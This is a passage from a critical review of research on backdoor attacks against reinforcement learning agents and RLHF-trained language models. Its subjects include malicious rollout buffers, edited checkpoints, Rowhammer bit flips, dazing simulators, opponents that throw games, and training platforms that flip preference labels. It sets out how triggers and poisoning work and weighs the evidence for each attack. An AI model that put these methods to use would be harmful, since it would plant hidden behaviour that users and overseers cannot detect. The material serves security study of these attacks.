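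Liu and colleagues' argument that an attacker with this much control doesn't need a backdoor also applies here. It is a good objection when the attacker wants passwords or computing power. But a trained agent may later run in a robot or vehicle that the training computer can't reach, and a backdoor can let the attacker influence the agent's behavior there, which stolen files would not.

Vyas and colleagues also compare TrojanentRL too favourably with earlier attacks. They say that all existing attacks on agents require full access to the training process, but the weak version of TrojDRL needs only control over what the environment returns, and BAFFLE needs only a poisoned dataset. Neither runs code inside the user's training program, so in this respect both need less access than TrojanentRL.

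An attacker who publishes a widely used library also wouldn't know what task each agent would learn, whereas the researchers knew which game each agent would play. The buffer might be used in a project whose observations are joint angles rather than images, where a white patch would mean nothing. Even among Atari games, the same action number can mean "right" in Breakout and "up" in Q*bert. The attacker could target one popular task and reach fewer users, or settle for disrupting whatever the agent is doing.

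Vyas and colleagues also do not report a test in which a separate user installed the malicious library and trained an agent with it. Their experiments show what a malicious buffer does to an agent, but the evidence that one could reach a user comes from incidents with other software. In a later passage, they make a narrower claim of novelty: the threat was known in the wider AI literature, but nobody had implemented it for reinforcement learning. The experiments support this claim better than the claim that such backdoors were "unexplored".

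### InfrectroRL and the dormant pathway

InfrectroRL starts from an agent that has already learned to play well. The attacker alters a small number of weights so that one neuron in each layer becomes part of a pathway that responds only to the part of the image where the trigger will appear. The pathway should stay inactive, leaving the agent to play almost as before, until the trigger appears and activates it strongly enough to override the rest of the network and produce the target action.

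Editing a finished model avoids the main difficulty of attacks that work through rewards, which is that the agent must learn during training that the target action is rewarded. The attacker also needs no game, training data or reward function. According to Vyas and colleagues, the edit takes minutes on a graphics processor, while an attack that involves training takes hours or days.

| | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
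|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A rollout buffer that the user installs | A trained checkpoint that the user downloads or receives |
| What the attacker changes | Stored data during training | Weights after training |
| What the attacker must know | The form of the observations and the number of the target action | The architecture and all the weights |
| Who trains the agent | The user | Someone else, before the attack |
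| What happens after retraining from scratch | The same buffer plants a new backdoor, and a clean one does not | The backdoor disappears |
| Where a user could find the change | In the library's source code | By comparing the weights with a clean original |

InfrectroRL's results are close to perfect in the paper but much weaker in the thesis. Each cell again lists clean performance, drop in return and attack success rate, all as percentages.

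| Game | Paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 / 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 100 / 98.3 |
| Breakout | 100 / 98.7 / 99.9 | 100 / 98.7 / 40.0 |
| Q*bert | 85.2 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 46.0 / 35.0 |
| Space Invaders | 100 / 73.4 / 100 | 84.1 / 59.4 / 62.0 |
| Seaquest | 87.3 / 97.6 / 100 | Not reported |
| Beam Rider | 94.4 / 75.6 / 100 | Not reported |

Across the four games in both, the average success rate is 99.8% in the paper and 58.8% in the thesis. These differences are too large and varied to be typing errors. Vyas also writes in the thesis that InfrectroRL has a lower success rate than BadRL, which matches the thesis's figures but not the paper's. The dates don't show which set is the correction. The paper first appeared in July 2025 and the thesis is dated August 2025, but according to the university's repository, the thesis was accepted in March 2026, two months after the conference. A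 cautious reader would treat the success rate outside Pong as unsettled.

Vyas found that the method worked less well in some games, such as Breakout, so he disabled the pathway whenever the trigger was absent. The clean scores in his thesis come from agents modified this way. A checkpoint is only a file of numbers, so a separate program would have to inspect every observation and disable the pathway while the agent was running. An attacker who only uploads an altered checkpoint would not have such a program on the user's machine. The paper doesn't mention this step, so it is unclear whether its clean scores depend on it.

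Even in the paper's results, a high success rate doesn't always mean a large drop in return. In Space Invaders, the agent took the target action every time and still kept about a quarter of its usual score. Vyas and colleagues also tried different target actions and found that each did similar damage. They suggest that repeating almost any action leaves the agent stuck in a corner or in one place. These games are therefore a poor test of whether an attacker could produce a particular kind of harm.

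### The proof about clean performance

Vyas and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that InfrectroRL is hard to notice when the trigger is absent. They compare the original policy π with a policy π_p, from which they have removed the neurons in the pathway. If the pathway is completely inactive on clean observations, the backdoored agent has the same expected return as π_p. They then prove that

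|J(π) − J(π_p)| ≤ 2r_max [γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and δ measures how much the removal changes transitions between states. B measures the strength of the removed connections, and σ is the amount of randomness in the agent's actions. The smaller δ and B are, the closer the two agents' returns must be.

The bound is very loose at ordinary settings. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so two policies' returns can't differ by more than 100. With δ at only 0.01, the first term of the bound alone is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 198, which exceeds the largest possible difference, so the bound rules out nothing. The first term falls below 100 only when δ is less than about 0.005.

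The theorem also assumes a network with one hidden layer and continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, while the Atari agents process images with convolutional layers and choose from a short list of moves. Vyas and colleagues say that the result extends easily to more layers but leave convolutions to future research. The evidence that the tested agents play normally without the trigger therefore comes from their measured scores.

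### What happened against two defences

Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL against BIRD and SHINE, two defences that look for a trigger and then retrain the agent to remove its effect. The table gives the average score after each defence. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, and a normal agent averages about 600 in Space Invaders.

| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
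| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both defences restored good play in the agents backdoored with TrojDRL but failed almost completely against InfrectroRL in Pong and Breakout. In Space Invaders, scores after BIRD ranged from 115 to 620, so the agent sometimes played normally. The evidence that InfrectroRL can defeat these defences is fairly strong for Pong and Breakout, though the thesis again contains conflicting numbers. The average Breakout score after SHINE is 5 in the paper and in the thesis's table, but 8 in the thesis's text. For Space Invaders, the table has 190 and the text has 40.

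Neither table includes TrojanentRL. Vyas says in the thesis that he did not test it against defences because his aim was to show that such an attack was feasible. In the abstract, however, he writes that "the attacks" evade state-of-the-art defences, without excluding TrojanentRL.

The results for TrojDRL suggest that BIRD or SHINE would probably remove TrojanentRL's backdoor if the defender used a clean buffer, because the two attacks use similar triggers and false data, and their agents behave much alike. If the defender used the malicious buffer, the outcome would depend on whether the new false data could restore the backdoor. Comparing the two cases would directly test the paper's claim about persistence.

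### A backdoor through computer memory

Vyas's thesis also describes InfRLhammer, an attack that begins only after the user has deployed the agent. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. The flipped bits make the computer fetch some of the network's weights from the wrong place in memory. The agent then runs with some parts of its network replaced by other parts and responds to a trigger, although its training was clean and the model file on disk is unchanged.

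Vyas simulated these bit flips in software and left real hardware for future work. In the simulation, the attack success rate ranged from 41.6% in Breakout to 76.9% in Space Invaders, and the trigger lowered the return by 77.5% to 98.1%. Clean performance was 99.2% in Breakout but only 79.5% in Q*bert. For Pong, Vyas treats the 92.9% drop in return as a sign that the agent plays well without the trigger, but the drop measures the trigger's effect. The measure of play without the trigger is clean performance, which was 91.0% in Pong.

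He calls this one of the lowest-privilege attacks on agents so far because it needs no access to training. But the attacker must know the network's weights, have some sample observations, and be able to disturb chosen parts of the memory on the agent's computer. These requirements are demanding, and the simulation doesn't show that an attacker could meet them against a real system. The attack also involves no supplied component, so checking the libraries and the checkpoint before deployment would not prevent it.

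## Simulators and opponents that teach the backdoor indirectly

A malicious buffer plants a backdoor by writing false data into the agent's experience. An attacker who supplies part of the agent's environment can instead change what happens to the agent, without altering the reward function. When the trigger appears, the attacker makes the target action lead to a better outcome than any other action, so the agent learns to take it through ordinary training. Daze uses a simulator that punishes the agent for ignoring the trigger, while SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor) uses an opponent that lets the agent win points for taking the target action.

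### Why a simulator often cannot see the reward

Robot simulators usually leave the reward to separate code, which the user often writes. In a simulated crossroads that Rathbun and colleagues built to test Daze, the reward code gives a robot points for progress towards the far side, adds 200 when it arrives and subtracts 100 for a collision. The developer of a general-purpose simulator would not know these numbers, or even that the task was to cross a road.

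An attacker who writes the simulator but can't read or change the rewards can't use TrojDRL or SleeperNets, which write false rewards, or Q-Incept, which needs to read the true ones. The simulator must also return each new state immediately, so the attacker can't wait until the end of an episode to decide what to change.

A simulator installed as a library usually runs in the same program as the reward code, so malicious code in the simulator could search the program's memory for the rewards, much as a malicious buffer could. The restriction on reward access is more realistic when the simulator runs on another company's servers. Daze is therefore best seen as a test of how little access an attacker needs.

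### What happens when the agent ignores the trigger

On most steps, the malicious simulator behaves normally. On a small, randomly chosen share of steps, it adds the trigger to the observation. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same position without the trigger, and the agent continues as usual.
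- If the agent takes any other action, the simulator discards it and carries out random actions for several steps. Rathbun and colleagues call the agent "dazed" during this time.

Suppose a position is worth 10 to an agent that plays normally, but a series of random actions leaves it in positions worth 4 on average. If the trigger appears and the agent obeys, it returns to its original position, now worth 9.9 after one step's discount at γ = 0.99. If it ignores the trigger, the random actions follow and it can expect only 4. Obeying is better by about 6, even though nobody has changed the rewards.

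The target action may be very harmful in reality, such as driving forward at full speed at the crossroads. The agent never experiences this harm during training because the simulator, unlike a real robot, never carries out the target action while the trigger is present. The relabelled actions in Q-Incept create a similar false impression.

Daze also avoids the main weakness of fixed rewards, because the penalty for ignoring the trigger comes from the task itself. If a few wrong moves can lose the agent thousands of points, ignoring the trigger can too.

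While the agent is dazed, its observations carry a second mark, such as added noise. This probably helps protect clean performance, because the agent can learn that its actions have no effect when the mark is present without learning to expect the same in ordinary play.

The number of random steps is the distance between the agent's action and the target, multiplied by a number k, which was 8 in the main experiments. A robot command that misses the target by 0.5 therefore leads to four random steps. The robot's commands range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible distance is 2, which leads to 16. An agent that gets closer to the target does slightly better, even before it finds the right command. In an Atari game, where an action is either right or wrong, any wrong action leads to eight random steps.

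### The assumption and the two theorems

Daze depends on random behaviour being worse than deliberate behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy π reasonable if, in every state s,

V_π(s) > average of Q_π(s, a) over all actions a

V_π(s) is the expected return from following the policy, and Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once and then following the policy. Following a reasonable policy is thus always better than taking one random action and then returning to the policy. The researchers assume that for any policy that isn't reasonable, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state.

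From this they prove two theorems about optimal policies for the task as the malicious simulator presents it. Such a policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and it is also optimal in the user's original task when the trigger is absent.

The main idea of the proof is that an agent that always obeys never becomes dazed, so it can earn as much reward as the best agent in an honest simulator. An agent that sometimes disobeys spends part of its time acting at random, which by assumption lowers its reward, so it can't be optimal.

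The assumption is quite strong if taken literally, although Rathbun and colleagues describe it as "fairly weak". It fails if a task has even one state in which all actions are equally good, because the best possible policy does no better there than a random choice. Breakout has many such states, whenever the ball is far from the paddle. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may fail in some states, but argue that the attack should still work if the random actions are likely to lead to a state where a wrong move matters. This seems right for most tasks of practical interest, but the proof doesn't cover it.

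The theorems also assume that the reward depends on the action the simulator carries out. A user's reward code may instead use the action the agent sent. For example, many robot tasks penalize the agent for the force it uses, so obeying the trigger could slightly reduce the reward in a way the proof doesn't account for. If the reward depended only on the action the agent sent, the simulator could not influence the reward and Daze would fail.

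### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on PPO agents in three MuJoCo tasks, two robot tasks of their own and four Atari games. The success rates and returns below are averages over five training runs. "Dazed steps" are the additional steps on which the simulator carried out random actions.

| Task | Steps with the trigger | Dazed steps | Attack success rate | Return without the trigger | Normal agent's return |
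|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (robot) | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot) | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
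| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 |

The success rates were high throughout, and the agents generally kept most or all of their clean performance. The 1% poisoning rate understates how many steps the simulator altered in some tasks. In Half Cheetah, the simulator altered about 3% of steps, counting the dazed steps.

Some backdoored agents scored higher than normal ones, but this may be chance. In Hopper, the backdoored agent's clean return was 2,322 in one set of runs and 1,926 in a second set with the same settings, compared with 2,085 for the normal agent.

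The researchers also varied k, which is a good test of whether the punishment teaches the backdoor. In Hopper, with the trigger on 1% of steps, longer punishments raised the success rate, as expected if it does: 40.3% at k = 1, 69.9% at k = 4, 92.4% at k = 8 and 95.6% at k = 16. But doubling the share of triggered steps to 2% at k = 8 lowered the success rate to 85.8%.

Daze also works with algorithms other than PPO. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in all three MuJoCo tasks. With DQN and a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it succeeded 96.5% of the time in Q*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout, where results varied widely between runs. This may be partly because random moves are often harmless in Breakout. Raising the poisoning rate to 1% increased the success rate in Breakout to 90.1%.

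On the MuJoCo tasks, neither TrojDRL nor SleeperNets succeeded more than 65.5% of the time, even with full access to the rewards. This comparison favours Daze, because the other two attacks were designed for short lists of actions and the researchers had to adapt them to continuous actions. On the Atari games, the other attacks also did well.

A more important limitation of the MuJoCo results is that the trigger was an artificial flag, an extra number at the end of the observation. Rathbun and colleagues used it to compare attack methods, not trigger designs. The results show that a simulator can teach the target action without changing rewards, but not that an attacker could activate the backdoor later. A person standing near a robot has no way to set an extra number in its observations. The Atari trigger, a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard in the corner of the screen, is closer to something an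 agent might really see.

### Two robots and a foam cross

For the two robot tasks, the researchers used a more realistic trigger, a plus sign cut out of foam and hung from the ceiling in front of the robot. They trained the agents in PyBullet on images from a simulated depth camera, and slightly varied the simulated sign's size, position and depth values so that the agents would recognise the real one. They then ran the same policies on real machines.

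In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot had to wait for another robot before crossing. With the foam sign in view, the small robot drove into the other one. In the Waiter task, a larger robot carried a ball on a plate to a table. With the sign in view, it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for these tasks come from simulation, although the paper's results table lists them under real-world environments. The evidence from the real robots consists of videos, photographs and records of their velocities in runs with and without the trigger. In the Intersection records, the triggered robot drove forward and almost never turned. In the Waiter records, the robot moved forward with or without the trigger, but with the trigger it turned almost only left.

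This is good evidence that a backdoor learned in a simulator can survive the move to real hardware, but it doesn't establish how often. The researchers also made the rooms and simulations as alike as possible, using flat walls to hide the background. The velocity records don't include a normal robot facing the foam sign, so they can't rule out that an unfamiliar object would confuse any robot. Confusion is a less likely explanation, though, because both robots did what the attacker had chosen.

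### An opponent that loses on purpose

Developers who train an agent to play a competitive game often download a trained opponent for it to practise against, as Liu and colleagues explain in their summary for ICML 2026. In SCAB, the attacker supplies this opponent, which can't read or change the victim agent's observations, rewards or weights.

The attacker prepares three networks before releasing the opponent. The first plays to win, and the second plays to lose as quickly as possible from any position. In Pong, the second network avoids the ball. In Boxing, it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist. In Surround, where players must avoid walls, it steers into the nearest one. The third network works out the victim's latest move from changes on the screen, with more than 99.5% accuracy.

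A short program switches between these networks during the victim's training:

1. The opponent plays to win. At each step there is a small chance that it starts the trigger.
2. It performs the trigger, which is to do nothing for four steps.
3. It goes back to playing normally while the detector checks the victim's next four moves.
4. If the victim also does nothing for four steps, the opponent plays to lose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Then it plays to win again.

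BACKDOORL also trains an agent to lose, but the victim learns to imitate that agent. In SCAB, the attacker's own agent loses, and the victim's rewards are genuine points from the game.

SCAB differs from Daze mainly in that the victim actually loses reward by taking the target action during training. The attacker also decides in advance how much reward the opponent gives away, so SCAB has the same weakness as TrojDRL's fixed rewards. For example, if the victim loses 6 points by standing still, it learns the backdoor when the opponent gives away 8 points but not when it gives away 5.

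In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained another network to choose the best moments to start the trigger during training, hoping to need fewer triggers. The victim obeyed the trigger more than 80% of the time in training, but only 12.4% to 26.2% of the time in later Pong tests. The network had chosen moments when standing still did no harm, so the victim had not learned to obey when standing still would hurt its play.

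### How often the victim obeyed

Liu and colleagues measure how often a randomly timed trigger makes the victim perform the whole four-step response. The table gives this success rate for a 3% chance of starting the trigger during training. Agents without an LSTM's memory see only the latest ten frames.

| Game | PPO | PPO with LSTM | DQN | DQN with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
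| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |

The rates range from 31.4% to 91.3% across twelve cases, so the paper's abstract describes only the best case when it gives a figure of over 90%. Memory made a large difference, and the researchers suggest that it helps the victim connect its response with points that arrive many steps later.

Even the lower rates are probably not chance. In Surround, the four-step pause occurred only 0.7% of the time when the PPO agent with memory faced a normal opponent, compared with 83.2% after the trigger. In Pong, a control agent trained without the attack averaged between 18.9 and 19.4 points however often its opponent stood still, so the trigger doesn't harm a normal agent.

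The largest fall in points was in Boxing, where the average return of the PPO agent with memory dropped from 82.6 to 13.1. The opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, and a trained network chose the moments that would benefit the opponent most. Standing still for almost a third of the match might make an observer suspicious. With the trigger on 10% of steps, the return fell only to 67.9.

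The attack also sometimes lowered clean performance. In Pong, a PPO agent without memory scored 18.9 after normal training, and 18.8, 15.3 and 12.2 after training with a 1%, 3% and 5% chance of the trigger. The trigger success rate was 33.4% at 1% and almost the same at 3%, so an attacker who went from 1% to 3% would have gained very little and run a greater risk of discovery.

Liu and colleagues say that the attack leaves no noticeable difference in the victim's training statistics. Their most detailed comparison uses the 1% setting, not the 3% setting of the main results. Even at 1%, the average game of Surround grew from 1,241 steps to 1,837. A user who had never trained against an honest opponent might still not notice, because they would have nothing to compare this with.

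The 3% is also hard to compare with the poisoning rates of other attacks. The published algorithm indicates that the opponent has a 3% chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play. If so, it plays normally for about 33 steps on average and then stands still for four, so the trigger takes up roughly a tenth of all steps, not counting those on which the opponent deliberately loses.

The researchers also do not report how much the success rates varied between training runs. Two results suggest the variation could be large. For a PPO agent with memory in Pong, they tested a trigger of three idle steps and a response of three downward moves. One table gives the success rate as 67.3% and another as 39.7%, apparently for the same settings.

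Liu and colleagues also adapted the attack to team games, where the malicious agent is the victim's partner. The partner plays badly when the victim disobeys, rather than rewarding obedience, which makes this version closer to Daze. In a four-player version of Pong, it succeeded 41.7% of the time at the 3% setting. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the original form of the attack succeeded 78.0% of the time, but the victim's average return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7, a loss that a careful user would probably notice.

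### Fine-tuning, and what the opponent has to contain

In Surround, Liu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the agent further against honest opponents. After 128,000 additional steps, the trigger success rate had fallen only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and most of the drop came in the first 102,400 steps. When the trigger was present on 30% of steps, the agent's return recovered from 0.7 to 3.1, compared with 9.4 without the trigger.

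Much longer fine-tuning might work better, since Atari agents often train for millions of steps, but progress would probably be slow. Honest opponents rarely stand still for four steps in a row, so the agent seldom sees the trigger and has little chance to learn that obeying it is no longer rewarded.

The researchers acknowledge that the attacker has to distribute a program as well as a set of weights. The opponent has to keep count of the reward it has given away and switch between different kinds of behaviour, which is slightly more than an ordinary neural network can do. A user who accepts only weight files would not receive a working attack, and a user who reads the program might become suspicious because the opponent contains a network for losing.

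Isolating the opponent would not help, however. Even on a separate computer, receiving only the screen and returning only moves, it could still teach the backdoor if it could read the score from the screen. The buffer in the rollout buffer attack could not be isolated this way, because it has to handle the training data.

### Earlier attacks that changed the agent's world

Researchers had studied how to steer an agent by changing its environment well before Daze. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who changes either the rewards or the transitions of a task so that the agent learns an entire policy the attacker has chosen. The attack has no trigger, so the agent always behaves as the attacker wants.

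Rakhsha and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to the task that makes the target policy better than every other policy by some margin ε. Checking every policy soon becomes impossible as the task grows. With ten states and four actions, there are already 4¹⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, alternatives to the target policy. They prove that the attacker only needs to check policies that differ from the target in a single state, which leaves 30 in this example.

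An attacker who can change rewards freely can always succeed. Success is harder, and sometimes impossible, if the attacker can change only the transitions. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 in every state and the target action always gives 0, the first action is better wherever the attacker sends the agent next. Daze would face the same obstacle in such a task if the reward depended only on the agent's command.

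Daze needs less knowledge than these earlier attacks. It works without knowing the rewards, while Rakhsha and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the original rewards and transitions. Their 2020 attack, however, had to make the target action attractive in the task's ordinary states, whereas Daze adds new states marked by the trigger, where the simulator's author can decide what the target action does. A follow-up to the 2020 attack, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), extended the method to attackers who change rewards and transitions together.

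*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), a predecessor of SCAB, studies an attacker who controls a second agent during the victim's training. The attack is implicit because the attacker never edits the victim's rewards or transitions, but affects both through the second agent's behaviour.

The simplest example is a game with one move. The second agent plays a or b, and the victim plays a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 point for matching the other agent's move, r points for doing nothing, and 0 points for a mismatch. If the second agent always plays a, the victim should also play a. An attacker who wants the victim to do nothing can make the second agent choose between a and b at random, so that trying to match earns only 0.5 points on average. Doing nothing is then the best choice if r is 0.6, but if r is 0.4, no behaviour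 by the second agent can make the victim prefer it.

For larger tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Attacks on particular tasks can still work. In one of their experiments, the second agent controlled the demand for a warehouse's goods, and the attacker could use that agent to make the victim follow a chosen rule for buying stock. The attack took more effort as the attacker's influence over the second agent decreased, and in some settings their algorithms found no solution.

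The opponent in SCAB can do more because it reacts to what the victim has just done. In the example with r = 0.4, suppose the game continues for two more rounds. If the victim does nothing in the first round, the second agent plays a in both later rounds and the victim earns 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4. If the victim plays a instead, the second agent chooses at random afterwards and the victim earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 on average. Doing nothing is now the better choice, which was impossible to achieve in a single round. SCAB's goal is also easier, since it only has to control a few moves after a trigger rather than the victim's whole policy.

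These papers narrow the claims that Daze and SCAB were first. The idea of changing transitions to steer an agent was about six years old when Daze appeared. Two years before SCAB, Mohammadi and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of an agent that attacks another during training. Daze and SCAB added a trigger and a plausible way to deliver the attack, through supplied software.

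### Backdoors assembled from shared policies

In decentralised reinforcement learning, several agents train separately, regularly share their policies, and continue training from the average. A malicious participant can therefore influence the others without supplying a simulator or an opponent. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, proposed splitting a backdoor between several malicious participants. Each shares a policy containing only a fragment of the backdoor, and averaging the policies combines the fragments.

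They illustrate the idea with a maze. One attacker learns in a maze where an obstacle blocks the left half of the shortest path, and another where it blocks the right half. Each can still get through, so each policy looks fairly normal. An agent that combines the two policies learns to avoid the path altogether, even though its own maze has no obstacle.

The shared policies in this attack already contain the backdoor, and the attack doesn't make the target action more rewarding. It is therefore closer to a malicious checkpoint than to Daze or SCAB. Averaging can weaken the backdoor. Suppose two of ten participants are malicious, and their policies each give the target action a probability of 1 when the trigger is present. If the eight honest policies each give it 0.25, the average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.25)/10 = 0.4. Fragments of a backdoor would presumably have a weaker effect than a complete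 one.

Gao and colleagues offer a proof that the assembled backdoor closely approximates the intended one. It bounds the difference between the two policies by 2LB, where L is how sharply the policy responds to changes in the observation and B is an upper bound on the size of a triggered observation. But by their measure, two sets of action probabilities can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if LB is less than 1, which the proof does not ensure. The proof also averages only policies that contain a fragment, leaving out the honest participants.

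In Gao and colleagues' experiments on Breakout and Seaquest, the trigger clearly lowered the agents' scores, with an effect similar to TrojDRL's. They present these results as graphs of the score during training and give no attack success rates, so it is hard to judge whether the agents took the target action or simply played badly. They also argue that fragments are harder to detect than a complete backdoor, but they don't test this with a detector.

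## Training platforms, reward models and verifiers for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the training software they use comes from other people. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models through the data this software processes, but have rarely made the software itself malicious.

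### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, describe the task as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so answering a question needs no simulator, and the hard part is the reward.

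In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a score. If R(c, o) is the score of response o to prompt c, the predicted probability that people prefer o to another response o′ is

Pr(o ≻ o′ | c) = σ(R(c, o) − R(c, o′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

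A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%, and equal scores mean 50%. PPO then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that this check, the verifier, compares a response with a known solution or runs the response's code against tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times and calculates the advantage of response i as

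Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, including text that the verifier did not check.

| Supplied part | What it does | What a malicious version could change |
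|---|---|---|
| Training platform | Trains the reward model and the language model | Preferences, rewards or weights |
| Preference store | Holds prompts, pairs of responses and people's choices | Which response counts as preferred |
| Reward model | Scores responses | The scores |
| Verifier | Checks answers | Which answers earn a reward |
| Task environment | Gives an agent its tasks, tools and web pages | What the agent observes, and often the reward |

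Entezami and Naseh report more than 8 million downloads of the training platform TRL and more than 24,000 of another, OpenRLHF. The attack on PyTorch Lightning showed that criminals can take over this kind of training library.

### A platform that flips the user's preferences

In March 2025, four months before Vyas and colleagues called component backdoors unexplored, Entezami and Naseh described an attack through the training platform. The user supplies clean preference data, and the platform's code searches it for a topic the attacker has chosen. If the data contains that topic, the code swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of the relevant pairs. Training then proceeds as usual. Users whose data doesn't contain the topic get a normal result.

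In the experiment, the user wants to reduce hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. A small network with an accuracy of about 93% marked a quarter of the pairs as containing hate speech. Entezami and Naseh flipped the preferences in 25% to 100% of the marked pairs, or roughly 6% to 25% of all the pairs they took. They then trained reward models based on the small networks DistilBERT and GPT-2, and used them to train three versions of GPT-2 with 117 to 762 million parameters.

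Flipping a minority of the pairs should weaken the reward model's preference for inoffensive responses, and flipping a majority should reverse it. Suppose people always prefer the inoffensive response, and the platform flips a quarter of the pairs. A reward model that fits this data will predict a 75% preference for the inoffensive response, which means scoring it about 1.1 points higher. If the platform flips half the pairs, the two responses score the same, and if it flips three-quarters, the offensive response scores about 1.1 points higher.

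Flipping every hate-speech pair lowered the reward model's test accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% for DistilBERT and from 66.7% to 63.4% for GPT-2. If the test data had the same share of hate speech as the training data, a complete reversal on that topic would reduce accuracy by about 8 points, so DistilBERT seems to have learned most of the reversed preference and GPT-2 less than half of it. Flipping 25% of the pairs lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for DistilBERT and 1.0 point for GPT-2, which a user with no clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

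Entezami and Naseh evaluated the language models by scoring their responses with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell after training with a corrupted reward model, even at the 25% level, but the pattern varied between models. They present these results as graphs and give no attack success rate. The scores are also a rough measure, because the clean reward models matched human judgements only about two-thirds of the time.

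The attack has no trigger, so it causes general misalignment on a topic rather than planting a backdoor. The platform chooses which users to harm, but the finished model gives worse responses whenever the topic comes up. A user who set out to reduce hate speech would probably test for it and might well find the problem. The attack enters through a component in the narrow sense. Once the platform has flipped the labels, training is the same as with a poisoned dataset, so the main novelty is the entry point.

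### Poisoned preferences with a trigger

Flipped preferences can produce a backdoor if the attacker also adds a trigger to the prompts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr used this method to make a model comply with harmful requests. It worked at poisoning rates of 5% and above.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same rate, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs, but found almost no effect on the language model after PPO. They label this result as coming from their smallest model, but they also say that a combined attack succeeded in the same test and that the smallest model completely resisted that attack. It is therefore unclear which model they used.

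The combined attack starts earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example responses. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90% at that stage. PPO with a clean reward model then reduced the rate to nearly zero, but with a poisoned reward model the backdoor still worked in the larger models. The poisoned reward model seems mainly to have stopped PPO from suppressing a backdoor that was already there.

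In both of these studies, the attacker corrupts the reward model through the preference data. The reward model's code has not been tampered with, and its supplier is honest.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied how few preferences an attacker needs to flip. Their attack has no trigger and aims to make the model learn a particular policy overall. They analyse DPO with a simplified kind of policy and prove that each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed vector:

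Δg = o × β × Δψ

Here o is +1 or −1 depending on the original preference, β is a training setting, and Δψ is the difference between the two responses' features. The vector stays the same as the model's weights change during training, so the attacker can treat the problem as choosing flips whose vectors add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient that would otherwise pull training away from the target policy.

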